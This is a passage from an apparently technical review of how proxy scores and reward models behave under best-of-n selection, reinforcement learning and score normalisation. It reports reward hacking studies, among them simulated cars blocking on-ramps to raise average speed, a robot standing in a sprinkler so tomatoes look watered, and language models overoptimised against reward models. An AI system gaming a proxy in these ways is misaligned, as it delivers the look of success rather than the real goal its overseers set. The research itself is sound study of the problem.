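The integral runs from F = 0 to F = 1. The second term is the probability that the winner is wrong. Any of the n answers could be the winner, each is wrong with probability 1 − π, and ψ(F) is the probability that another answer scores below it. Raising ψ to a high power leaves only the start of the curve, where F is close to 0 and ψ is largest.

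Among answers that score above a threshold, the share that are right is πT/(πT + (1 − π)F). As n grows, the winner comes from ever higher scores, and T/F approaches the slope of the curve at its start, k. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, the accuracy approaches

kπ / (kπ + 1 − π)

If the curve starts above the origin, some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, and the accuracy approaches 100%.

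Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and compare two proxies that both have an area of 0.8:

- Proxy H scores 60% of the right answers above everything else, and gives all the remaining answers the same score.
- Proxy K scores 60% of the wrong answers below everything else, and gives all the remaining answers the same score.

| Answers drawn, n | Accuracy with proxy H | Accuracy with proxy K |
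|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 45% | 36% |
| 16 | 88% | 38% |
| 100 | 100% | 38% |

Proxy K can rule out many wrong answers, but it does not separate right answers from the wrong ones that remain. Once the pool almost always contains an answer from K's top group, drawing more answers does not improve K's picks. Proxy H's picks keep improving because each new answer is another chance to find one that H correctly identifies as right.

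A user cannot tell from results at small n which kind of proxy they have. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a proxy's accuracy levels off below 100%, other proxies can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen n, yet approach 0% or 100% as n increases further. Accuracy can approach 0% only if the proxy's curve bends upwards somewhere. If the curve never does, drawing more answers cannot lower the accuracy, but its final level remains unpredictable.

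In tests with Qwen3 and Llama models on a few school mathematics problems, the theory closely predicted best-of-n accuracy from each judge's ROC curve, estimated using 1,000 generated answers per problem. On one problem, several judges gave almost identical results up to n = 3 but diverged for larger n. The same happened over the whole GSM8K test set, where a small judge (Qwen3-4B) and a larger one (Qwen3-32B) performed equally well with few answers but not with many.

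### From pairs to larger groups

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between pairwise and best-of-n accuracy in *Time to REFLECT*, a study of research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report. The researchers copied records of the agents' work, inserted one flaw into each copy, such as a false citation or a poorly chosen search, and checked whether language model judges scored the original higher.

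When judges scored whole records and reports separately, even the best ones succeeded on only 45.7% of pairs for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report. A tie counted as a failure, so an accuracy below 50% does not mean that a judge preferred the flawed version.

The researchers then grouped each original with four to seven flawed copies, and counted a success only if the original scored strictly higher than every copy. Accuracy fell more sharply for the records of the agents' steps than for the final reports. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that reports are easier to compare because they are shorter, while flaws in the records may be scattered over many steps.

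Part of this drop is arithmetic. Random scores without ties would put the original first in half of all pairs, but in only a fifth of groups with four flawed copies. Pairwise accuracy therefore overstates how often a judge will find the one unflawed candidate, but the lower figure does not show that the judge orders individual pairs less well in a group. The lower figure also does not measure regret, since some of the flaws, such as a grammatical error, would harm a user much less than others, such as an invented finding.

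### Insufficient, but not useless

Ye and Zhang's theorem shows that a high correlation cannot guarantee a good choice without further information, such as a limit on the largest error or evidence about the candidates competing for selection. They stress that correlation can still be useful. The theorem also considers the worst case, in which the mistake affects the top of the ranking. If a proxy swapped one random pair of neighbours in a ranking of 100 candidates, the chance that it swapped the top two would be only 1 in 99.

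The judges in Landesberg's comparison also support the use of correlation. The overall correlation overstated how much each judge would gain but ranked all five correctly. The within-prompt correlation was closer to the actual gains but swapped two of the judges. Five judges are too few to show which measure is generally better, but either would have identified the best judge here.

Correlation can also give a reasonable forecast of the average result. Ma and Zhao trained 12 proxies on the neural networks in NAS-Bench-201, and their Spearman correlations with the true accuracies ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. If proxy scores and true accuracies were jointly normal, proxies with these correlations would on average pick a network at about the 88th to 92nd percentile from a pool of 100. The proxies' actual picks ranged from the 79th to the 94th percentile. The forecast was about right for the group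 but missed most of the variation between proxies.

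## What happens when the search pushes harder or leaves the tested candidates?

Every metric in the earlier sections is an average over some distribution of candidates, such as a random sample from the pool or a language model's ordinary responses. A search changes that distribution by returning candidates with unusually high scores. The harder it selects, the fewer tested candidates resemble the ones it returns. Some searches also generate candidates unlike any in the test.

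Suppose 99% of a language model's responses to a prompt have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores all of these exactly right. The other 1% have a flaw that makes their true value 0, but the reward model scores them 1.1. Across all responses, this proxy looks excellent, with an MAE of 0.011 and a linear correlation of 0.93. But best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever it draws one, so the average true value of its choice is 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

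| Responses drawn, n | Chance of picking a flawed response | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

The true value peaks at about n = 10. Beyond that point, more search makes the result worse, although the proxy and its test results stay the same.

### The density ratio

Let P be the distribution of candidates in the test and Q the distribution of candidates that the search selects. The density ratio Q/P is the number of times likelier a candidate is under the search than in the test. If this ratio never exceeds κ, then, as Ye and Zhang prove,

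average squared error under Q ≤ κ × average squared error under P

Weighting each candidate's squared error by its density ratio turns the average under P into the average under Q. No weight is larger than κ, so the average absolute error of the selected candidates is at most √(κ × MSE).

For best-of-n, κ is n, because the winner's density n·u^(n−1), given earlier, never exceeds n. In the example above, the MSE over ordinary responses is 0.0121, so the bound for n = 16 is 0.19. The MSE on the selected responses is 0.18. A search that always returns the same one of 1,000 candidates has a κ of 1,000. If the proxy is wrong by 10 on that candidate and right on the rest, the test MSE is 0.1, but the squared error on the candidate the search returns is 100.

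Ye and Zhang extend this to regret among a fixed set of finalists. Let q be the smallest weight that Q gives to any finalist.

1. The squared error of one finalist, multiplied by its weight, cannot exceed the average under Q. Its squared error is therefore at most κ × MSE / q.
2. Regret is at most twice the largest error, as an earlier section explained.

regret ≤ 2√(κ × MSE / q)

Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, there are ten equally weighted finalists, and the test MSE is 0.0001. If the finalists make up only 1% of the test distribution, κ is 100 and the bound is 0.63. If they make up half of it, κ is 2 and the bound is 0.09. The same MSE therefore gives a much stronger guarantee when the test gives more weight to the finalists. If the test gives any finalist no weight, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

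Ye and Zhang tested this mechanism on surrogates for removing parts of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models. They varied how much weight their design gave to a fixed comparison set. In all 16 planned comparisons, less weight on that set went with larger errors or more regret within it. The bound held in all 73,728 cases but was often many times larger than the actual regret, so it is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting its size.

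### Low error can still lead to high regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply similar reasoning to reward models. They measure a reward model by ε², its expected squared error over responses from the original language model. For rewards between 0 and 1, once n is large enough, the regret of best-of-n is at most of the order

C log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

Regret is measured relative to a better policy, and C measures how much more likely that policy is to produce its own responses than the original model is. A large C means the original model rarely produces good responses. As n grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good response, while the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

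Huang and colleagues construct problems in which C is small but regret does grow in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed bound on regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), so reducing ε by a factor of eight reduces the bound by a factor of only about four. Fluri and colleagues (2024) state the general conclusion in the title of their paper on learned rewards, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

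These are worst cases, but the pattern also occurs in practice. When Huang and colleagues used a reward model called OASST to choose answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as n increased. Their alternative method selects a response with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a cutoff, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This limits the density ratio however many responses the method draws, so the resulting guarantee is proportional to ε and does not get worse as n increases.

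### Learning to rank does not remove the problem

Training a surrogate to rank designs instead of predicting their values might seem to avoid this problem, since a search mainly needs the order. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, show that it does so only in part. They study searches that have only a fixed set of past measurements, and define ranking error as the probability that a surrogate puts a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their bound has this form:

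ranking error ≤ error on training pairs + terms for model complexity and sample size + L × (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the distance between the near-optimal designs and the better designs in the training pairs, d₂ is the corresponding distance for the worse designs, and L limits how quickly the loss can change between designs. More data reduces the sampling term, but it reduces the distances only if the new data comes from closer to the best designs.

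Lyu and colleagues also argue that ranking losses have better guarantees than squared error. Their bound for squared error contains a factor of 8/γ², where γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and a worse one. With γ = 0.1 the factor is 800, so even an MSE of 0.001 gives an uninformative bound of 0.8. They say the advantage depends on a small γ, a low ranking error in training and a moderate shift.

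The comparison is weak evidence because a method with a looser upper bound does not necessarily perform worse. The bound for squared error also replaces the error on near-optimal designs with the error on the training data. The two can differ greatly, but the bound has no term for this distribution shift.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of distance by training surrogates on the worst 60% of sampled points from the Branin function, a standard test surface with three peaks. With squared error and with two ranking methods, the ranking error increased as they included test points further from the training data. Their own method, which had the lowest error, trains mostly on pairs that match one of the best available designs with a worse one. This moves the training distribution closer to the region with the best designs.

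On the five Design-Bench tasks described earlier, this method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, compared with 2.6 for Tan and colleagues' ranking method. The two methods' scores differed by at most 0.011 on any task, and in most cases the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

### Correlation that breaks down under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. To count as a proxy, a reward must have a positive linear correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. **Reward hacking** occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

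The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never related to the goal, and optimisation fails if it yields a lower true value than the base policy. In the example with flawed responses, the correlation is 0.93, and best-of-100 counts as reward hacking because its average true value is 0.36, compared with 0.50 for a random response.

One of their cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimised for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move faster but kept the cars behind them from getting on.

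Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage such a proxy can do. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let w be the density ratio of the new policy to the base policy. The quantity χ² is the variance of w under the base policy, which is zero if the policy has not changed. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The bound follows in three steps:

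1. Write the proxy as r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.
2. The average of Z under the new policy equals the average of (w − 1)Z under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ².
3. The proxy gain is therefore at most r × (true gain) + √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

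Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and optimise the policy against the worst of them. This gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table applies both bounds to a proxy with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9. All gains are in standard deviations.

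| n | Proxy gain | True gain if jointly normal | Guarantee, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guarantee, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.86 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | −0.61 | −0.60 |

With light selection, a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary responses guarantees a real improvement. At n = 100, the same correlation is compatible with either a gain of 2.26 standard deviations or a loss of 0.60. Neither bound covers behaviour that the base policy never produces, because its responses contain no evidence about the proxy there.

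The bounds suggest penalising a policy for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings. Apart from the traffic simulation, they were:

- a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions
- a diabetes simulation whose proxy favours saving money on insulin
- a language model trained on a small reward model, with a larger one as the truth
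- a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes them all appear watered

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
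| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimising it without a penalty did worse than the base policy. Optimising the same proxies with the penalty led to improvements. However, the table uses the best penalty strength for each setting, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the strength this way is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

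Liu and colleagues instead choose r by the policy's worst-case reward. Their policies remained competitive with those of Laidlaw and colleagues on the true reward and had better worst-case rewards, which is unsurprising because they optimised for worst-case reward. Their worst-case figures also exclude any runs that reached situations the base policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit.

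### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Whether harder selection keeps helping depends largely on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Suppose half of the candidates are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0. The score is the true value plus an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Compare two kinds of error:

- **Normal errors**, for which very large values are extremely rare.
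- **Heavy-tailed errors** with density (2/π)/(1 + x²)², a rescaled t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Very large values are uncommon but far less rare than under a normal distribution.

Both proxies have an MSE of 1 and a linear correlation of 0.45 with the true value. The heavy-tailed proxy has the smaller MAE, at 0.64 against 0.80. If T(x) is the chance that an error exceeds x, the share of good candidates among those scoring above t is

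T(t − 1) / (T(t − 1) + T(t))

because a good candidate needs an error above t − 1 and a bad one needs an error above t.

| Score above | Share good, normal errors | Share good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 85% |
| 2 | 87% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 58% |

At a low threshold, the proxy with heavy-tailed errors selects better than the one with normal errors. As the threshold rises, the share of good candidates among those that pass approaches 100% with normal errors but falls back towards 50%, the same as choosing at random, with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a bad candidate needs an error of 10 to pass and a good one needs an error of 9. With normal errors, the bad candidate is thousands of times less likely to pass, so almost every candidate that passes is good. With heavy-tailed errors, the two are about equally likely to pass, and a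 high score mostly indicates a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of candidates above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

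The usual safeguard in reward training is a penalty on KL divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. It only needs to produce responses with a very large score t about c/t of the time. This adds roughly c to the average score, and the added divergence becomes negligible as t grows. The policy's other responses stay the same, so the true value hardly improves.

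Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses generated by a Llama model, but harder to classify on random strings. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only small gains, on strings that the Llama model would almost never write. These results suggest that the errors in these models are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may differ.

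They also note that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice, and this dependence can make the outcome worse than heavy tails alone would. In the example at the start of this section, the overrated responses are also the worst ones, so hard selection pushes the true value below average, not just back to average.

### How far the true reward rises before it falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's preferences, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. The true reward first rose and then fell, with both best-of-n and reinforcement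 learning.

Simple curves fitted the results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in true reward is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

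The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline can be slow. If the true reward peaks at n = 100, it does not return to its starting level until n is about 5 million.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors could not have produced these curves, because the true reward would then have kept rising with the proxy score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes an initial improvement followed by a decline as the common pattern when a reward model stays fixed.

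Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M pairwise comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can achieve an average gain above

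σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each part of the minimum comes from a different limit. A policy within a divergence of K from the original can raise a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, so the gain cannot exceed that of picking the best relevant response among those 2M. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound.

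To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the preference labels.

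More data therefore allows a stronger search, but with sharply diminishing returns. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula also suggests letting K grow in line with log(pM), which for best-of-n means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

The new formula describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it, because the theoretical limit levels off instead of falling. The researchers also needed the true rewards to find each peak. In both studies, these "true" rewards came from another reward model, so neither study shows directly where human judgements of quality would peak.

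### Testing at the strength the search will use

These results support calculating metrics on candidates that the search itself selects or generates. For best-of-n, the most direct metric is the average true value of the winner, plotted against n. One batch of responses is enough for the whole curve. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. score a large batch once, then average the true value of the top-scoring response over subsets of each size n.

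Proxy models need to be tested at several values of n because results at small n do not predict results at larger n. In the example with flawed responses, a test at n = 4 would not reveal the collapse by n = 100. A single measure of ranking order has the same limitation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that accuracy alone may not fully reflect over-optimisation.

Random test samples also become less informative as selection gets stronger. Reweighting m random candidates to represent the winners of best-of-n gives about as much information as observing m/(1 + χ²) winners directly. For m = 1,000 and n = 100, that is only about 20 winners. When true evaluations are limited, most should therefore go to high-scoring candidates, with a smaller random sample to check the rest of the range.

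Reinforcement learning and gradient ascent can produce candidates that no random sample contains, so the test has to use the candidates they produce at several stages of optimisation. A best-of-n test at the same KL divergence is not a reliable substitute. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the true reward and to damage it. The two methods were more similar when compared at equal proxy scores, but reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak in true reward.

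## When do the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order?

Best-of-n and shortlists use only the order of the scores. Other uses depend on how far apart the scores are, or on whether they exceed a fixed threshold. A proxy with perfect rank correlation can still fail at these other uses, which is the strongest reason to keep measuring error.

### Policy gradient needs scores that differ

Policy gradient training depends on how far each score is from the average, so it hardly changes the policy if all the likely responses have almost the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread with **reward variance**, the variance of the scores across the responses that a policy generates for one prompt.

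Suppose a policy writes three responses with equal probability, and two reward models both rank them correctly.

| Response | True value | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |

1. The mean score, weighting each response by its probability, is 0.5 for both models.
2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0 and 0.25 for the wide model, and 0.0001, 0 and 0.0001 for the narrow one.
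3. The averages of these squares are the reward variances, 0.17 and 0.00007.

In the simplest policy, each response has its own adjustable parameter, and softmax turns the parameters into probabilities. The first training step changes each parameter in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. For response C, this product is 0.17 with the wide model and 0.0033 with the narrow one. The narrow scores are the wide scores divided by 50 and shifted by a constant, so training follows the same path but takes 50 times as long.

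Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming exact gradients and very small training steps:

1. A small reward variance implies a small gradient. For the simple policy above, the squared length of the gradient is Σ πᵢ²(sᵢ − s̄)², where πᵢ is the probability of response i. This cannot exceed the reward variance, Σ πᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)², because πᵢ² is at most πᵢ.
2. The higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.
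3. The policy therefore changes slowly, and so does its average true reward.

The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the starting policy. Dividing V by 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy, so training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

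An inaccurate reward model can also train a policy quickly. Suppose the model scores the best of 100 responses far above the rest, but ranks the other 99 in reverse. It orders only 2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy improves quickly if it already writes the best response fairly often. By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

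A higher learning rate would fix the narrow model in the example, but not a model that gives responses clearly different scores on some prompts and nearly equal scores on others. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same limitation and also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. When Razin and colleagues tried it, their results did not change.

### Experiments with reward variance

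Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, a policy gradient method, and treated the scores of a separate reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved the order of the responses to every prompt. They then rescaled each model's scores to the same overall spread.

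| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

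The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and the true reward could start to fall.

Across the six proxies, reward variance had a linear correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and 0.94 for the average of reward variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only six models, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation fell to 0.41 for reward variance alone and to 0.89 for the combined measure.

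A reward model needs to be accurate as well as have a wide spread of scores. Among four public reward models, optimising against the one with the highest reward variance increased the proxy reward the most, but that model was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true reward. The best choice also depended on the language model being trained, because a reward model may separate one language model's responses but not another's.

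### Algorithms that normalise the scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so the wide and narrow models above would give practically identical updates for a group with one copy of each response. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, this division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores, so training uses only their order.

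Unlike standard GRPO, RLOO, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation. The correlations that Razin and colleagues found with RLOO may therefore not carry over to standard GRPO. They used GRPO only to repeat their comparison across language models.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)). According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so very easy and very hard prompts count for more.

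*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to normalise for each prompt. It shows that the objective curves less sharply on prompts with low reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps there. In the paper's experiments, this normalisation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference to a 7-billion-parameter one.

But normalising also enlarges errors. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ in quality by a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. About 99% of the variance in the scores is then error, yet GRPO gives these scores the same spread as the scores for a prompt whose responses differ greatly in quality.

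*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on reward model scores. Leaving out the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems, where the right-or-wrong rewards contained no noise.

For policy gradient, users should therefore report the spread of the scores within each prompt as well as pairwise accuracy, using the policy's own responses. With GRPO, they should also compare this spread with the typical error on the same prompts. Overall MAE is less useful because it counts errors that all responses to a prompt share, which are removed when the prompt's average score is subtracted, and some other errors that can help training.

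### Penalties and costs

When reward training includes a KL penalty, the size of the scores affects where training ends as well as how long it takes. If the penalty has weight γ, the best policy has a known form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score/γ)

A score difference of d therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(d/γ). In the three-response example with γ = 0.1, the best policy writes response C 99% of the time under the wide model but only 37% of the time under the narrow model, however long training lasts.

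A smaller γ would correct a proxy whose scores are all too close together, but it cannot correct uneven spacing. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) compares two responses that would beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference. But Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so the two scores differ by 2.3, and with γ = 1 training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten.

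The researchers instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which preserves the order but reduces the factor to 1.01. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between improvement and divergence from the starting policy.

The sizes of the scores also matter when designs have different prices. Suppose design A is worth 10 and costs 3, while design B is worth 12 and costs 6. A is the better buy because its net value is 7, compared with 6 for B. A proxy that doubles both values still ranks the designs correctly by worth, but it gives net values of 17 for A and 18 for B, so the buyer chooses B. Adding a constant to every value would not change the choice between A and B, but it could make a worthless design look better than buying nothing.

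When a search weighs scores against a penalty, an evaluation should report the mean absolute error (MAE) in the penalty's units alongside the rank correlation. For a KL penalty, calibration is more relevant than MAE. Calibration here means that the difference between two responses' scores matches how often people prefer the higher-scoring one.

### Sums of several proxies

A developer who wants responses that are both helpful and safe may add the scores from two proxies, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Suppose the true objective is the sum of the two values below, and the helpfulness proxy's scores are three times too large.

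| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | True sum | Sum with helpfulness trebled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The search should pick Y but picks X. Each proxy has perfect rank and linear correlations with its own objective, so neither correlation reveals the problem, but the helpfulness proxy's MAE of 7.3 does.

*Two is better than one* (2026) describes a language model trained on two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a different scale. When the researchers combined the rewards before normalising, one influenced the training updates about ten times as much as the other.

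Normalising each reward separately removes such differences in scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that it also keeps information that GRPO loses. Suppose one response fails two pass-or-fail tests, and a second passes either one or both. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so it gives the second response 0.71 in either case. Normalising each reward before adding gives it 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both. In five training runs on a task that required using software tools, models trained this way scored higher than those trained with GRPO on both correctness and format.

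However, normalising can exaggerate a minor reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines groups in which every attempt fails, so all the attempts get the same main reward. If the attempts differ only in a small bonus, GRPO scales those differences up to full size, which almost cancels the low weight the developer gave the bonus.

Even when the scales match, a high score on one objective can make up for a poor score on another if the scores are added. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A second beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Both responses have summed Bradley–Terry scores of 4.39. If the two judgements are independent, the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both objectives, and the second has a 45% chance. Adding the logarithms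 of the probabilities ranks the first response higher, because it gives the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

When proxy scores are summed, users should report each proxy's spread and its MAE in shared units. They should also calculate the rank correlation between the combined score and the combined true objective, and recalculate it whenever the weights change.

### Thresholds and constraints

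The sizes of the scores matter when candidates must meet a threshold, because an error shared by every candidate can change which ones pass. If three designs are worth 4, 6 and 8 and the minimum is 5, a proxy that scores each one 3 too high ranks them perfectly but wrongly passes the design worth 4.

Reward models trained on pairs have no natural zero point, so best-of-n may return the least bad of several poor responses. Converting scores to percentiles does not solve this, because one response can beat 90% of the others and still be unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting the people who label the data reject every response. The score is then

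score = log(probability of choosing the response) − log(probability of rejecting all)

A positive score means the response is more likely to be chosen than rejected. In a test on film reviews, a search with a threshold based on these scores returned 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-n.

In engineering, a threshold often represents a safety limit. *Decision-Aware Evaluation of Physics-Informed Surrogates* (2026) compares models that predict how candidate shapes respond to a load, with the aim of finding the lightest shape that meets the constraints. In one test, the model with the smallest error on the response curves approved unsafe designs at a rate of 40%, and only 2 of its top 10 choices were correct. A model with an error about 50% larger met the safety constraints and got all 10 right. As in the search for stable crystals, the decision depends mainly on errors near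 the limit, so a low average error is not enough.

One solution is to use the proxy only for clear cases. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) gives each prediction an error band calibrated on held-out data, and runs the full simulation whenever the band crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 10 and a band of 1.5 either way, the method would rely on the proxy for a score of 12 but run the simulation for a score of 11.

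Calibrating on random candidates can still mislead when a search pushes its choices up against the limit. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove this with a simple construction:

1. A design has two quantities, u and v, each between 0 and 1. It is safe if u + v ≤ 1, but the proxy ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1.
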